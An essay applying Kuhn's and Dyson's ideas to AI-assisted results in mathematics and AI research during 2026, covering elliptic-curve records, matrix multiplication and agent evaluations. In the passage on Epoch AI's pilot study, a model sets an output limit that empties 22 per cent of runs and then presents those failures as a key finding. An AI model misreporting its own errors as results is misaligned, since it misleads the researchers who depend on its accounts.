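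The theorem changed the field's concepts very little. Researchers had already worked out what the conjecture would imply, for instance that many standard approximation methods are about as good as efficient methods can be. Someone who left complexity theory in 2015 would understand the theorem's statement and most of its consequences, though not the code. If theorists find other uses for the code, the content test could eventually give a different result.

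### Elliptic curves and a technique from 2006

The year's records for elliptic curves came from a much older idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists look for its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. The curve y² = x³ − 2 passes through (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000, and similar steps produce infinitely many more points. This one starting point generates them all, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

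In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found that slicing a particular surface in the right way yields curves of high rank, including one of rank at least 28. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that their AI system, Claude, beat the old record in days. By November several groups had found three curves of rank at least 32. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part in the search, estimated that he and others had gone through about 10¹⁹ curves.

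All these curves came from Elkies's technique. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb called AI "a real participant in the search" but pointed out that a human had constructed the necessary geometric object two decades earlier. The records are tool-driven on the timing test, since the idea was twenty years old and the AI-assisted search was new. But they don't fit Dyson's pattern very well, because the search found larger examples of a familiar thing and nothing new to explain.

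The substitution test is harder to apply here because ordinary programs can sift through trillions of curves. In June, David Renshaw of Carnegie Mellon University had also set up a public leaderboard for the search, and some of the gain may have come from the attention and computing power it attracted.

Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks settling this would take a "genuine new idea". New records did not appear every week after August, as Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected. Weekly records would have suggested that somebody had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. Li's work still follows Elkies's approach, but it goes beyond a longer search of the same surface. Li has found several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's, which for years was the only useful one.

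### Matrix multiplication

AI systems have worked on multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) both by searching within an existing approach and by finding a new one. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A four-by-four matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are themselves two-by-two matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

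AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, reduced this to 48 for tables of complex numbers, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person gives the system a working program and a way to score it. Language models suggest changes to the program, and the system runs and scores each new version, keeping the better ones to change further. When the methods are applied repeatedly to larger n-by-n tables, the number of steps grows as n^2.807 for Strassen's method and as n^2.792 for the 48-step method. Theorists already knew methods with much lower exponents, so this was a small improvement to one line of work.

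AlphaEvolve also made tools for AI research. It made a multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their total training time by about 1 per cent. An engineer could have made this kind of improvement, given enough time. It is a case of AI helping to build AI, but each such gain is small, so many would have to add up to make a large difference.

OpenAI's October release contained a method whose number of steps grows as n^2.25, and Aaronson described the approach as completely different from the one behind the previous records. For tables with 10,000 rows, n³ is 10¹² and n^2.25 is 10⁹, a thousandfold reduction if one ignores constant factors, which may be so large that nobody ever uses the method. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent. Aaronson found this more shocking than the method, because he had never expected a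 proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was exactly 2.

So an AI system proved something that many experts believed to be false. AI also answered a question about building quantum operations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most people expected. These results resemble Kuhn's anomalies, but they corrected beliefs without changing the concepts used to state them. Complexity theory never required the exponent to be 2, and the definition of the exponent has not changed since 1969.

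Aaronson also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. If they worked independently, neither company's model was essential to the result. Similarly, several optogenetics laboratories got the new channel working within about a year of one another.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September 2026, before OpenAI released its Unique Games proof on 6 October, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Tao posted their declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

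The medallists wrote that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the methods until a student could learn them from a textbook. A solution can now come before any person has the insight. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without stopping.

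The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that, apparently, almost none of the proofs had been understood by any human yet. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. But when she asked OpenAI's Astra model what the central construction achieved, it put together an answer from claims scattered through the paper. AI may therefore reduce the work of understanding proofs as well as add to it.

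People absorbed an earlier result much faster. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured a limit. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). They probably had to understand much of it to do so.

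Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though its proof fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

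Nguyen's example shows that a community can use a theorem without any one member understanding all of it. But a paradigm must also give researchers a model for working on their next problems, and the Unique Games code can't yet do that for people who don't understand it. AI systems might use the code in further proofs before people do. Kuhn gave no rule for that case because he wrote about communities of human scientists.

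### AI research on machine learning

Machine learning research also has scores to aim at, but each attempt takes compute. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, self-distillation policy optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, and their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's improvement.

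This is a demanding test, because the human technique had worked, and many human research projects fail. It also involved only one technique. But it measures invention more directly than most tests of AI research do, and the agents did poorly.

The research group Epoch AI, which ran that test, also tried models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65 per cent of the criteria for human employees. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

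That mistake matters especially in tool-driven discovery. Röntgen had to distinguish a new kind of ray from a fault in his equipment, and the physicists Galison studied checked new instruments against familiar results for the same reason. A researcher who can't tell a surprising result from the effect of a bad setting will announce many false anomalies and may overlook a real one.

In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Claude Fable 5.2 still averaged 82 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks.

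METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar contrast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, counted as the time a skilled person would need. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

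AI systems have invented a new code in complexity theory but fallen back on old ideas in machine learning. Automatic checking is probably part of the reason. A system that can test proofs can discard many bad attempts, but no automatic test rejects a dull research plan. Some of the gap may also reflect stronger models or larger budgets, since OpenAI has used internal models for some of its mathematics, while Epoch AI and METR tested public ones.

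AI can still speed up a laboratory without inventing much. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from new methods and how much from doing routine work faster.

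Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reason for caution about the longest task lengths. He compared forecasters' estimates, derived from general capability scores, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An estimate of 33 hours would correspond to about one hour of actual work at OpenAI.

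### Ideas before and after someone tries them

A research idea can look original and still fail. Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested AI-generated ideas in two studies of language-processing research. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts and a language model generated ideas on the same set topics. Other experts, who didn't know which ideas were the model's, gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones. But only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct.

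In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper, which experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

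Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of published papers, because talented researchers could not choose the ideas they preferred. But the sample was small and the language model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems can do. It does show that people can overrate ideas that haven't been tested, which is a reason to give more weight to proofs and completed experiments than to lists of promising directions.

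### AI agents and normal science

*The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes Denario, a research assistant made of several cooperating AI agents that propose an idea, check the literature, write and run code, and draft a paper. The team used Denario to produce papers in fields from planetary science to medicine, and experts in each field assessed them. One paper applied methods from quantum physics and machine learning to astrophysical data. The team recommends using such systems to explore many possibilities superficially, while people pursue the most interesting ones in depth.

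They also suggest that AI agents may unsettle what Kuhn called normal science. Kuhn thought that this routine work exposes anomalies, so anomalies might accumulate sooner if agents did far more of it. Agents could also combine methods from fields whose researchers rarely read each other's papers.

However, agents that learned from a field's existing papers may treat its assumptions as settled. Scientists who use AI already tend to work on a narrower range of topics. Finding anomalies faster would help only if someone could distinguish them from mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's output limit.

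Nothing in this record is yet a new paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Most of the famous results answer questions that people had already posed, which is what Kuhn meant by solving puzzles, although experts had failed to solve them for decades. The Unique Games code and the new approach to matrix multiplication are the most likely exceptions, since either could become a model for later work. It is too early to tell, because by early December mathematicians had been trying to understand the code for only two months.

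AI companies have aimed their models at well-known open problems because a solution is easy to recognise. This choice also makes other contributions easier to miss, such as a useful new definition or a question nobody had thought to ask.

### Fields that need experiments

Machines have carried out experiments for some time. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues describe Adam, a robot scientist that formed hypotheses about genes, tested them with laboratory robotics and interpreted the results, as the first machine to generate scientific knowledge independently of people. A later system that combined AI with robotics to discover new materials led to serious debate about how to validate its findings. Chemists may have to make a material again to settle such a debate, whereas mathematicians can use a proof checker.

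The speed of checking matters as much as its reliability. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

Done one after another, 300 one-hour attempts take less than two weeks, while 300 attempts that each require a six-month experiment on mice take 150 years, or a year and a half if split among 100 laboratories. Thinking faster would help only if it raised the chance that each attempt succeeds or led to a quicker experiment. The same arithmetic underlies the compute-bottleneck argument, which applies to machine learning when a test needs a large training run.

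Slow checking also makes the AI systems harder to train. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's report, reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

A system that only thinks might still produce some revolutions in experimental science, as Copernicus and relativity suggest. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before 1905 and asking it to resolve the puzzles that Einstein resolved that year. They would have to keep all later physics out of the training data, and there may not be enough text from that period to train a capable model.
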